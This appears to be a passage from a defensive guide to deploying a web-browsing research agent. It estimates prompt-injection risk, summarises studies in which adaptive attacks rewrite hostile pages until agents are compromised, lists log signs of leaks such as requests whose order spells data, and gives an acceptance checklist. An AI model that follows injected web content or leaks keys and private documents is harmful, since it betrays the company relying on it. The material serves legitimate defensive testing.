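The earlier estimate for the electricity run assumed that 5% of hostile pages compromise the agent, which gave a 0.6% chance of compromise per run. Sixty clean tests are barely enough to support that assumption. At 0.6% per run, the chance of at least one compromise over 500 runs is 1 − 0.994<sup>500</sup>, or about 95%.

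The next table repeats the calculation for larger tests, still assuming 120 pages per run and one hostile page in 1,000.

| Clean tests | Highest success rate per hostile page | Chance per run | Chance over 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 0.58% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.12% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.012% | 6% |

These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. If the tester repeats six wordings ten times each, the 60 results are weak evidence about other wordings. Counted as six attempts, they would be compatible with up to 39% of similar wordings working. Testing many different wordings is better than repeating a few.

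Both the 5% and the 95% are too optimistic if attackers can keep rewriting their pages until an attack works. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested this on 1,024 tasks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. After up to 64 attempts per task, the rate was 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95% for five other models. Attacks that only had to change the agent's answer, which for a research agent is its report, worked far more often than those that had to change something on a website.

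If every hostile page succeeded 31% of the time, the rate measured for Claude Sonnet 5, the chance of compromise per run would be 3.7%, and the chance of at least one compromise would reach 95% after about 80 runs instead of 500.

How much attackers gain by adapting their attacks varies. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) raised the average success rate against eight web agents only from 15.2% to 20.4%, with strict limits on what the attacker could change. A defence that stops every fixed attack can also make the agent complete fewer ordinary tasks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a detector cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to 0%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adapted attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

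Attackers don't necessarily need access to the company's own agent to create pages that fool it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that pages that fool one agent also fool others, and reports average compromise rates above 90%.

### Signs of compromise in normal operation

Tests end before real use begins, so the builder also needs to know what an ordinary run looks like. The most useful signs of a problem are differences from earlier runs or between two logs that should agree.

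| Sign | Possible innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's bill lists calls that the broker didn't make | Another team uses the same key | Revoke the key first, then compare the times |
| A public search contains a term from the planning document | The user put the term in the question | How the public agent got the term |
| Dozens of requests to one unfamiliar site, with addresses that differ by one letter | An alphabetical list of tariffs | Whether the order of the requests spells anything |
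| The script runner tries to look up a domain name | A library checks for updates | The script and its packages |
| The number of API calls doubles | A regulator has split its data into more pages | Repeated calls and retries |
| A supplier wins on a measure that no earlier report used | A real change in the market | How many independent sites use the measure |

Most alarms will be false. At a compromise rate of 0.6% per run, 500 runs contain about three compromises. An alarm that goes off by mistake in 2% of clean runs produces about ten false alarms in those 500 runs, so even if it catches all three compromises, only about three of 13 alarms are real. A person can review 13 alarms, but not if each one requires reading 120 pages, so each alarm should link to the exact request or file that caused it.

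### A short acceptance checklist

For each protection, the builder should decide which column describes the set-up.

| Protection | The system enforces it | It relies on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Private documents | The agent that searches the web can't open them | The agent has them, and its prompt forbids sharing |
| Keys | Only the broker holds them | The model can read them but normally doesn't repeat them |
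| Destinations | The proxy refuses forbidden requests, even from a script | The model avoids suspicious addresses |
| Hostile files | The parser runs without keys or a network connection | The model judges whether a file looks safe |
| Costs | The broker stops at a fixed limit | The model decides when it has searched enough |
| Later runs | A new run finds no marker | The model deletes its files when it finishes |
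| Prices | Fixed code compares the decisive ones with the regulator's table | The model picks sources that seem reliable |

Every protection in the middle column should pass every time, including when a script attempts the forbidden action. For each protection in the right-hand column, the builder should record the number of failures, attempts and different wordings, along with the model version and the date. The company should accept one of these protections only if it could tolerate the damage from a failure. If the protection for private documents or keys is in the right-hand column, the set-up isn't ready for confidential work, however good the model's score.

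The builder should repeat the tests after every change to the model or the harness. In Rahman and Kim's experiments, the same Llama model leaked the token in 62.5% of reworded attacks with one harness and in 21.2% with another, which also ran a less compressed version of the model.
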